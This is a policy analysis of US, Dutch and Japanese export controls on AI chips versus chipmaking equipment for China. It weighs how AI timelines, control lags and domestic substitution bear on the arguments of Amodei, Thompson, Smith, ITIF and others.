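# Chip controls or equipment controls: how AI timelines bear on what to deny China

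## Where export controls act, from chipmaking machines to AI systems

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States uses them to limit how much advanced artificial intelligence (AI) China can build. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important makers of chipmaking machines outside the United States, have adopted similar rules. The controls act at two main points. Chip controls cover finished AI chips, also called accelerators, which developers use to train and run AI models. They also cover access to those chips. Equipment controls cover the machines that make chips and the parts, materials and servicing that keep production going.

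Chip controls and equipment controls both limit China's compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. It cites expert estimates that one leading model could need millions by 2030. A country can buy these chips or make them, and the United States restricts both. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, explained why in a 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The bureau judged that AI chips could help China design weapons and run mass surveillance, and that domestic production would give China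 the same chips.

### Machines, materials and the wafer

A chip starts as a small area on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a fabrication plant, or fab, the wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machines, which add and remove material until the surface carries complete circuits. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of a new fab at $10–20 billion, with machines accounting for 70 to 80 percent.

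Few companies can build these machines. The leading ones are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai in Japan, and ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands. Japanese firms are also strong in materials such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the circuit pattern is formed.

A lithography machine prints that image by projecting light in the pattern of the circuit onto the coated wafer. The shorter the wavelength, the finer the lines it can print. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light, which lasers generate and large mirrors focus. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring the technology to market. The most advanced machines are about as big as a school bus and weigh 180 tons, and IAPS gives a top price of nearly $400 million. EUV machines may not be exported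 to China, and ASML said in June 2026 that it has never shipped one there (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

Chinese fabs instead use immersion DUV lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength more than ten times longer than EUV's, and a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. ASML dominates this market too. Controls on these machines are only partial. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites officials as saying that the American limits begin at the performance of one ASML model, the Twinscan NXT:2000i, so some less capable immersion machines can still go to China.

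A fab can push an immersion machine beyond its natural limit through multi-patterning. It splits one layer of the circuit into two or more coarser patterns and prints them one after another, slightly offset, so that together they form lines finer than a single exposure could. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, produces "7-nanometre" chips in this way, including AI chips for the technology company Huawei. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing process, or node, and a lower one means a newer process.)

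Each extra pass in multi-patterning takes up machine time and can be slightly misaligned with the last. These errors lower the yield, which is the share of dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) that work. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, the fab gets 48 usable chips at a yield of 80 percent and 24 at 40 percent, with the same machines and the same silicon.

American equipment controls require a licence to send a machine anywhere in China if it is useful only for making advanced chips. Many other machines, which deposit films, etch them or measure the result, work for both old and new processes, and CSIS calls them "node-agnostic". Exporters need a licence for these only if the buyer is on a restricted list or intends to make advanced chips. Whether a licence is needed therefore often depends on what the buyer declares, since a machine for a 28-nanometre line may work just as well on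 a 7-nanometre one. An American supplier that knows a Chinese fab is making advanced chips is barred from selling it almost anything, including materials.

Machines also need regular maintenance and spare parts. Servicing controls ban companies from maintaining, repairing or supplying parts for machines already delivered. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was pressing the Dutch government to stop Dutch companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms had bought before the Dutch controls began.

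### From logic die to AI chip

The logic die does the calculating in an AI chip. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its own logic dies, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic dies. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC is their main producer inside China.

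Controls also apply to foundries. Since 2020 an American rule has stopped TSMC from making Huawei's designs because TSMC uses American machines. Foundries must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip if its designer lacks US approval, and they can rebut that presumption only in certain ways. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed those ways in November 2026.

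A logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can pass to the processor in a given time. When it is low, an expensive processor sits idle waiting for data. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis says that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate supply. The leading Chinese memory maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

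Until December 2024, Chinese firms could buy HBM in bulk. A rule issued that month restricts sales by "memory bandwidth density", a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Selling HBM with a density above 3.3 to China requires a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. According to an analysis cited by CSIS, this blocks everything newer than HBM2, a generation from 2016. Chinese buyers may still get HBM2 if they do not put it into AI chips.

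Packaging joins the logic die and the HBM into one unit. The standard method for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places them side by side on a shared base with dense wiring. The presumption about unapproved designers that applies to foundries also applies to specialist packaging companies. The December 2024 rule also restricts machines that make the vertical connections in advanced HBM. IAPS finds that Chinese equipment already matches foreign machines for the simpler work of packaging and testing chips.

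Chip controls in the narrow sense apply once an AI chip has been packaged and is finished. They set performance thresholds above which an exporter needs a licence to sell to China. Both the thresholds and the licensing policy have changed over time. The US government has changed its policy on Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the more powerful H200.

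### From server to deployed model

Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro mount AI chips in servers, and operators link thousands of servers in a data centre. The American licence requirement still applies once a controlled chip is in a server, because the rules also list computers that contain such chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest data centres in the West, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among the large Chinese operators. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict this route in November 2026 with its announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

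A developer trains a model in the data centre, where chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China. Export rules no longer restrict this step directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for some model weights, but the Commerce Department announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster dates the formal removal of the weights control to November 2026.

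The last stage is deployment, when a company runs its trained model for users. This is called inference, and it takes chips for as long as people use the model, so a shortage can hurt a company that has already trained a good one. Chip and equipment controls can affect Chinese models only through the compute available for training and inference.

### The main rules up to December 2024

US export rules apply directly to American companies, but they reach Dutch or Japanese machines only through further legal provisions. One covers foreign products whose American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 percent. Another, the foreign direct product rule, covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. Where neither was enough, the US government had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own controls.

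- 2019, the Netherlands. The Dutch government had licensed ASML in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes how American officials audited the machine, found less than 25 percent American content and turned to lobbying. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the Dutch did not renew it.
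- October 2022, the United States. The bureau imposed controls on AI chips, on computers containing them and on equipment for advanced chips. It also restricted the help that Americans may give to advanced chip production in China.
- 2023 to January 2024, Japan and the Netherlands. Both governments introduced equipment controls similar to the American ones, as Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, recounts. The Japanese rules took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls were in force by January 2024.
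- October 2023, the United States. One rule added further machines. Another adjusted the thresholds for AI chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries, to make it harder for buyers to route chips around the controls.
- December 2024, the United States. The bureau restricted HBM for the first time across the whole of China. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 24 newly controlled types of equipment, three types of software and 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements.

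The last of these rules extended the foreign direct product rule so far that a foreign machine can now fall under American jurisdiction if it contains a single chip that American equipment helped to make. In practice, that means nearly every machine on the market. Shipments from countries with equivalent controls are exempt, and Japan and the Netherlands also have a wider exemption, so allied governments still have a say over what their companies sell from home. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would reduce that say. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the bill in effect to bar ASML from selling new machines to China and from servicing those already there.

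### AI timelines and the lag of a control

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a very high level of capability, such as doing the work of a skilled researcher without help. They matter to export policy because compute may matter far more in some years than in others. The critical date is when a country's share of the world's AI compute matters most, for example when AI begins to sharply speed up AI research. Nobody knows when that date will come, or whether there will be a single such moment.

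Every control also has a lag, the time between a change in the rule and its effect on the AI systems that a country can train or run. And its effect may end, once domestic substitution (replacing an imported product with one made at home) has filled the gap. If a government adopts a control in year *t*, the lag is *L* years and the effect then lasts *D* years, the control bears on a critical date *T* only if

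*t* + *L* ≤ *T* ≤ *t* + *L* + *D*.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, a chip control adopted at the end of 2026 with a lag of a year and a half and an effect lasting five years would matter from mid-2028 to mid-2033. An equipment control adopted at the same time, with a lag of five years and an effect lasting ten, would matter from the end of 2031 to the end of 2041. If the critical date falls in 2029, only the chip control helps; if it falls in 2032, both do; and if it falls in 2035, only the equipment control does. Older rules have already had time to work, seven years in the case of the Dutch refusal of 2019.

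Disagreements about export policy often start with *T*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the controls' success depends on whether transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes the economy, arrives within two to three years or takes a decade or more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser chip controls on the ground that AI progress had plateaued, a premise that no longer holds after the advances of 2026. A forum essay, *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, doubts that chip production policy helps on any forecast, because it comes too late if timelines are short, and a country gains more by putting AI to good use if they are long. After an exchange with the commenter Erich Grunewald, the essay's author accepted that export controls on chips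 probably would matter.

A government that wants to limit China's compute at the critical date has to decide whether to withhold finished chips, chipmaking machines, or both, and each control has a drawback. Withholding chips works within a year or two, but it may push Chinese firms to build substitutes, which would weaken the control over time. Withholding machines limits everything that Chinese fabs can produce, but a new restriction may not reduce their output until after the years that matter most.

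## The case for denying finished chips while AI advances fast

Around the turn of 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems on some tasks and cost much less to train. Chip controls had been in force for more than two years, so the releases raised the question of whether the controls worked. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. He tied their value to the expectation that very powerful AI would arrive soon.

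Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers spend more compute on training them. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. New techniques keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance, he guesses by about fourfold a year. Developers spend the savings on training better models, because those are worth so much to them. V3 fits this pattern. It performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and he estimated that the trend alone would by then have made models of their quality three to four times cheaper to train. V3 was also weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for roughly another factor of two in training cost. The trend therefore predicted that V3 would cost about eight times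 less to train than they did.

Cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, both sides would have powerful AI, in what he called a "bipolar" world. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI systems can help build better AI systems. He did not expect the two sides in a bipolar world to stay even, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base to support them.

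Amodei has continued to predict an early date. In January 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, though he granted that progress might not continue at the same pace. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, the essay behind that report, he added that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period very likely falls within those years. Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), predicts that transformative AI will have arrived by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would go without chips, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and that is a reason to judge each step of the argument on its merits.

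### More AI workers as well as better ones

A country needs chips to run AI models as well as to train them, and the number of copies it can run at the same time depends on its chips. Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, made this point in a comment on David Manheim's essay *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*. He argued that if the United States keeps ten times China's compute, it will have ten times as many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), even if the two countries' models are equally good. He thought the American agents would probably be better as well.

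The arithmetic is simple. If a country has compute *C*, uses a share *s* of it to run agents, and each agent needs an amount *c*, it can run

*N* = *sC* / *c*

agents at once. With equal *s* and *c*, a tenfold lead in *C* gives a tenfold lead in *N*. But the shares may differ. If Chinese companies used 80 percent of their compute to run models and American companies 40 percent, with the rest going to training and experiments, ten to one would shrink to five to one. A Chinese model that needed half the compute per agent would halve the lead again. And ten times as many agents may produce much less than ten times the results where the work has to wait for a factory or a laboratory.

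Ten to one is a fair reading of the published estimates of America's lead over China in computing power, although they measure different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by Scott Alexander, puts America's total compute at ten times China's and growing. Anthropic cites a study that expects a lead of about eleven to one if the United States tightens its restrictions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looked only at chips made in 2026 and estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times, depending on the number format the chips use, with no exports to China and no smuggling. America's lead in annual production can be far larger than its lead in chips already running, because China's stock includes many bought before the controls tightened or smuggled in since.

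The argument from numbers matters more to the case than its place in a forum comment suggests, because the argument from quality has a weakness. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, a small gap for such a large difference in compute. It blames smuggled chips, rented chips abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, closing those routes would widen the gap, to between 12 and 24 months in Anthropic's hopeful scenario. Another possible explanation is that model quality depends less on compute than Amodei assumed. Distillation lets a developer with few chips copy much of what a developer with many has learned, but the first developer would still lack the chips to run millions of copies of its model.

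Anthropic replies that better algorithms do not make up for missing compute, because finding them takes experiments, which require chips. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more compute gets more research done, and its lead compounds. Wildeford thinks a compute lead of two or three years could be decisive even without a sudden takeoff, for instance through better chip design tools or data centre cooling.

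Military planners have their own reasons to care about the number of chips. In ChinaTalk's autumn 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House and the State Department, describes thousands of drones constantly sending requests to AI models, which would need very large computing clusters to answer them. He also treats a country's chips as a single pool, so Chinese companies that run commercial services on American chips free Chinese-made chips for the army.

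### Why imports are the quickest route

Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that, of the energy, talent and compute that frontier AI requires, China meaningfully lags only in compute. Chinese developers agree that they are short of it. Lin Junyang, then a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years because of the compute gap, according to testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the problem is bans on advanced chips, not money.

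A company that can buy finished chips can fill a data centre with them within months, while building the fabs to make as many would take years. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, is still only a few percent of Nvidia's. China's compute over the next few years therefore depends heavily on what it can import, which is why advocates of chip controls expect denying chips to have its largest effect now.

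The decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 shows roughly how large that effect could be. In *America's chip export controls are working* (Noahpinion), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in chips made in 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times, depending mainly on how many chips Chinese companies wanted. No control on chipmaking machines could change the balance that much in one year. But the low estimate assumes that neither Washington nor Beijing limits the trade. Washington reviews H200 licences case by case, and *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) noted in June that Beijing had not yet approved the imports. McGuire had earlier read China's refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

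### Why most advocates want equipment controls too

Few people who want to deny China chips would sell it chipmaking tools instead. Amodei's 2025 essay dealt with chips, but his 2026 essay opposes selling China chips or the tools to make them. Anthropic wants the government to close the gaps in both its chip controls and its equipment controls. The White House called for the same in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Feith, a former official, reminded the Senate in June 2026.

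McGuire (2025) argues in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that chip controls need equipment controls behind them because America's power to restrict chips is "contingent on China not being able to make those chips itself". If Chinese fabs could buy every machine they wanted, domestic chips would in time replace the missing imports, and a ban on Nvidia's products would end its sales in China without much reducing China's compute. At the same hearing, Ball (2025) complained that Washington had tried to deny China advanced AI compute but had failed to deny it the machines needed to produce it.

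Smith argues that equipment controls also depend on chip controls. In his view, China cannot match American chip production largely because of equipment controls, and selling it H200s would fill the gap those controls created. Years of effort to keep EUV machines out of China would then do little to limit its AI developers, because they would be running chips that TSMC had made with EUV machines.

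A made-up example shows how much each control depends on the other. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI compute. Chinese fabs produce 4 units under tight equipment controls and 20 under loose ones, and Chinese companies import 16 units if chips are on sale and none if they are not. America's lead is then:

| | No chip imports | 16 units imported |
|---|---|---|
| Tight equipment controls | 25 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
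| Loose equipment controls | 5 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

Blocking imports multiplies the lead by five if equipment controls are tight, but by only 1.8 if they are loose. Tightening equipment controls likewise helps far more if imports are already blocked. The table does not show that a new chip rule affects China much sooner than a new equipment rule. Chip denial works as well as it does today because governments restricted equipment years ago. McGuire recounts that Washington restricted a Chinese chipmaker, Fujian Jinhua, from buying American machines in 2018, a year before the Dutch refused to allow EUV exports to China.

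Advocates differ on how far denial should go. McGuire told ChinaTalk that he would worry most about relaxing the controls on high-bandwidth memory, more than those on chipmaking machines. He was also open to letting Chinese companies rent American chips in the cloud, because the United States could cut off their access in a conflict, which it cannot do with chips it has sold. Anthropic regards renting chips abroad as a loophole that should be closed, and the Commerce Department moved toward closing it in November 2026.

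### A near date, controls that hold and little extra substitution

Versions of this case differ on how soon the critical date must come. Amodei's is strongest if it comes before about 2030. Wildeford thinks chip controls matter a lot until 2035, after which he expects that China could largely catch up in manufacturing. Smith's version does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. He wants the US to keep a technological edge for another five or ten years to deter a war over Taiwan, in the hope that China's leadership or the balance of power in Asia will have changed by then. His argument gives less reason, however, to favour chip controls over equipment controls.

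The controls also have to work at scale, though Amodei argued in 2025 that they did not need to stop every shipment. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some bought legally before a ban and some probably smuggled, and he thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Wildeford makes a similar point with Russian oil, which still reaches buyers despite sanctions but sells for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the Brent benchmark. Events since 2025 have weakened this argument somewhat. Anthropic's own paper cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because the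 rules at the time did not cover renting. Amodei's argument about scale applies to smuggling but not to legal rental, so the case for denying chips now depends heavily on how well the new restrictions on remote access work.

Denial could also hurt the cooperation that some people think very powerful AI will require. Manheim argued in his exchange with Wildeford that if AI takes off very soon, the most important task is probably for countries to work together to avoid losing control of it, and that fights over hardware make this harder. In a separate discussion of pausing AI development, Wildeford argues that China will agree to a pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. He adds that the controls have already done most of their diplomatic damage, and that easing them would not undo it. Anthropic likewise expects safety talks to go better from a position of strength, and fears that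 developers in a close race would skip safety tests. None of them cites a case in which a chip restriction has brought China to such an agreement.

Finally, the case for denial holds only if denial does not speed up China's own chip industry by much. McGuire, Smith and Bresnick all argue that it does not, because Beijing decided on self-sufficiency long before the controls and will pursue it whatever Washington does. McGuire says Beijing can reserve enough of the market to sell every chip that Chinese fabs produce, and then "every Nvidia chip goes in on top". Bresnick reports that officials have told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. If this quota works as intended, American sales add to China's compute without taking customers from Huawei. The quota would fail to protect Huawei only if Beijing relaxed it whenever better foreign chips were available.

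How much this last condition matters depends on the critical date. If denial leads China to build extra fabs that start producing in 2031, they will not affect the outcome if the critical date is 2028. If the critical date is 2035, the United States will have gained a few years of advantage but will face a stronger competitor at that point. Bresnick therefore calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

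## The case for selling chips and withholding the machines that make them

Denying China chips has a drawback if Chinese companies use the delay to learn to do without American products. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks the drawback is too great and would restrict chipmaking equipment instead. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published a month after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, he proposed letting Chinese companies, including Huawei, buy Nvidia's best chips and order chips of their own design from TSMC. At the same time, Washington would close the gaps in its equipment controls and cut SMIC and China's other foundries "off at the knees".

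Thompson grants that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI". He accepts this because he wants China to depend on Taiwan's factories, and he hopes this dependence will keep China from attacking them. The dependence has to last until the United States can make enough chips at home, so he would also subsidise Intel and new American fabs for older kinds of chip.

Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, had already asked whether the United States and its allies should prolong China's reliance on imported chips by withholding chipmaking tools, including less advanced ones. He called this a "jet-engine strategy" because it restricts tools and subsystems but not the final product, and he warned that it could be costly.

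### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which comes with a large stock of ready-made code and tools. Huawei has a rival platform called CANN. A ban on Nvidia's chips forces Chinese developers to switch, which takes time. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that developers who have switched may not want to switch back. Thompson thinks this is partly why Nvidia objects to the ban, in addition to the lost sales.

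When a Chinese company buys chips from Nvidia instead of Huawei, it also leaves Huawei with less to spend on its next chip and Nvidia with more. ITIF therefore supported the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales but opposed the 25 percent fee that came with it.

The White House reasoned in much the same way. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials planned to let approved Chinese buyers have chips about 18 months behind the best available, to keep them "hooked" on American technology. Thompson, writing on Stratechery, supported the decision as a return to the "Sliding Scale", the older American practice of selling technology some way behind the leading edge so that foreign buyers had less reason to develop alternatives. He thought the Biden-era controls had left the United States in a "messy middle", hurting Nvidia without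 stopping Huawei from building systems that could train large language models.

Some Chinese commentators fear the dependence that Thompson hopes for. ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* quotes one who worried that reliance on Nvidia's ecosystem "may prove impossible to reverse". The same commentary points out that H200s would help companies such as DeepSeek overcome their shortage of compute. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds that this trade-off between faster progress now and independence later recurs throughout the Chinese debate.

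The argument from revenue is weaker. In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), Thompson himself collected statements from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that they could not get enough computing capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that chips were the bottleneck. During such a shortage, Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it does not sell to China, and any capacity TSMC gave to Huawei would leave less for its other customers, most of them American. Nvidia is not short of research money either. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, puts its profits at up to $120 billion a year.

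Thompson's plan would also strengthen Huawei, whose rise he wants to slow, by letting it back into TSMC. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Albergotti that Huawei's chips are "lousy" because of export controls, such as the ban on TSMC supplying Huawei. Thompson admits that better Huawei chips would threaten Nvidia's dominance, and he would offset the threat by letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips.

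### Why machines are harder to replace

Thompson concedes a risk that denying China machines would push it to build its own, just as denying it chips might push it to make its own chips. His case depends on the machines being much harder to make than the chips. He writes that SMIC's 7-nanometre process relies almost entirely on Western equipment, and he does not expect SMIC to get much further until a Chinese company develops EUV lithography, which took ASML 17 years.

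Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described a similar pattern in February 2025 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. He said that American restrictions had slowed China's work on 5- and 3-nanometre chips but had sped up its production of much older kinds, because Chinese planners feared that Washington would cut those off next. If he is right, denying China technology does spur its industry, but the effort pays off sooner where the technology is easier. That supports withholding the most advanced machines more than it supports a ban as broad as Thompson's.

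Equipment controls also have wider support than chip sales. Smith finds very little debate about them. In April 2026, two senators, one from each party, and a Republican congressman introduced a bill to tighten them and bring allied rules into line, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

However, the two halves of Thompson's plan work against each other. Nvidia can take sales from Huawei only if Huawei has chips to sell, and tight equipment controls keep Huawei's output small. While the controls hold, imported chips mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips, as McGuire argues. If the controls fail, Huawei has more sales to lose, but China can also make more of its own chips and depends less on imports. The controls don't undermine the effect on software, because a Chinese developer who can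 get Nvidia chips has less reason to learn CANN, however few chips Huawei makes.

### China's reliance on Taiwan

Thompson made the argument about Taiwan as early as 2020, when Washington barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. He wrote that China and the United States both needed TSMC, so both would suffer badly from a war that destroyed it, and that cutting China off would weaken this deterrent. The International Center for Law & Economics describes two ways controls weaken it. Chinese companies that cannot buy from TSMC lose nothing if a war stops its production. Controls also encourage China to build its own advanced fabs, and once it has them, the old dependence may be impossible to restore.

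The United States depends on Taiwan more than ever. Patel said TSMC had built about 20 percent of its 5-nanometre capacity in the United States, but he expected the Arizona plant to stop producing within a year or two if TSMC's research centre in Taiwan disappeared. Thompson added that chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

Thompson also argues that denying China advanced AI would be dangerous if it succeeded. Amodei had compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles can easily reach. If the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC. Until now China has had reason to wait, because its military and industrial position improves every year. The prospect of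 American military AI that it cannot match would give it a reason to act early.

These arguments fit different AI timelines. China would need years to become dependent on TSMC again, so the deterrent would help little if the critical date is close. But the danger of an early attack grows as that date approaches, so this part of Thompson's case is strongest if very powerful AI is expected within two or three years. Noah Smith draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts because he expects an American technological lead to deter a war over Taiwan, though both are guessing how Beijing would respond.

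Dependence might also make Taiwan a more attractive target. National Institute for Public Policy (2024) cites the economist Chen Wenling, a former Chinese government official, who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry. The institute grants that such examples may not be conclusive, and Thompson notes that foundries "don't do well in wars". A captured fab would also need foreign parts and servicing. A more practical objection is that a government planning a war could stockpile AI chips beforehand, since those already in Chinese data centres would keep running after TSMC stopped.

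### Narrower versions of the case

A government could sell weaker chips than the ones Thompson proposes. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht reconstructs, without fully endorsing, an argument for selling China chips that suit inference. Patel put the H20's real-world computing speed at about half to 60 percent of the H100's, but the H20 has more memory and higher memory bandwidth, which makes it good at running models that reason at length.

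Leicht argues that Beijing would see a ban on inference chips as an attack on Chinese growth. The earlier controls aimed to stop China from developing frontier models and left its wider economy alone. But China's strategy is to use AI throughout the economy, which takes a great many inference chips. Beijing might respond to a ban by sabotaging American AI projects, restricting exports of rare materials or moving faster on Taiwan. If Washington believes it is winning a mostly commercial race, it has little reason to provoke any of this.

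Leicht expects China to build its fabs whatever Washington does, so he does not claim that chip sales would hold back SMIC. He thinks sales would only keep Chinese chips and software from working closely together for a few more years. The main weakness he sees is that every H20 sold to China frees a comparable Huawei chip for export, which would help China compete with American AI systems abroad. The case also depends on treating inference as the less dangerous use of chips. If the number of AI agents a country can run matters as much as Wildeford thinks, inference chips are among the most important to withhold.

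ITIF's position is closer to Thompson's, though it does not propose opening TSMC to Huawei. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (spring 2025), ITIF accepted the need to keep advanced AI chips from the Chinese military but called it a mistake to cut American companies off from the whole Chinese market. It praised the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict advanced chipmaking machines. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," it wrote. It acknowledged that toolmakers would lose sales and that China might eventually get around some of the barriers.

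ITIF's article defending the H200 decision also said that China did not need the chips, because it already had a quarter of the world's computing capacity and more than it could use. The same article reports strong Chinese demand for H200s. Both statements can be true if the spare capacity consists of chips poorly suited to advanced AI, but in that case the H200 would meet a need.

Of those who argue for selling chips to China, Nvidia has the most to gain. Fortune (2025) quotes Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, as saying that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang noted that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and called it a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Nvidia does not sell chipmaking machines, so equipment controls cost it little and hold back its Chinese competitors. This interest does not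 make Nvidia's argument wrong. But Huang has also said that China can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and Smith asks why China would need Nvidia's chips if that is true.

### What happens to the chips already sold

The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Patel as saying that the restrictions would lead China to win in the long term, "unless AI does something in the short-term". Timing matters because chip sales give China more compute almost at once, whereas any damage to its own chip industry shows only years later, when it has fewer fabs than it would otherwise have had.

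As a hypothetical comparison of the two effects, suppose that American companies sell China 10 units of compute a year from 2027, and that every chip, imported or Chinese, runs for five years. Suppose also that Chinese firms lose no output before 2030, since Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build, and then lose 5 units in 2030, 10 in 2031, 15 in 2032, and so on.

| End of year | Imported compute in use | Chinese compute never built | Net effect on China's compute |
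|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 2030 | 40 | 5 | +35 |
| 2032 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| 2034 | 50 | 75 | −25 |

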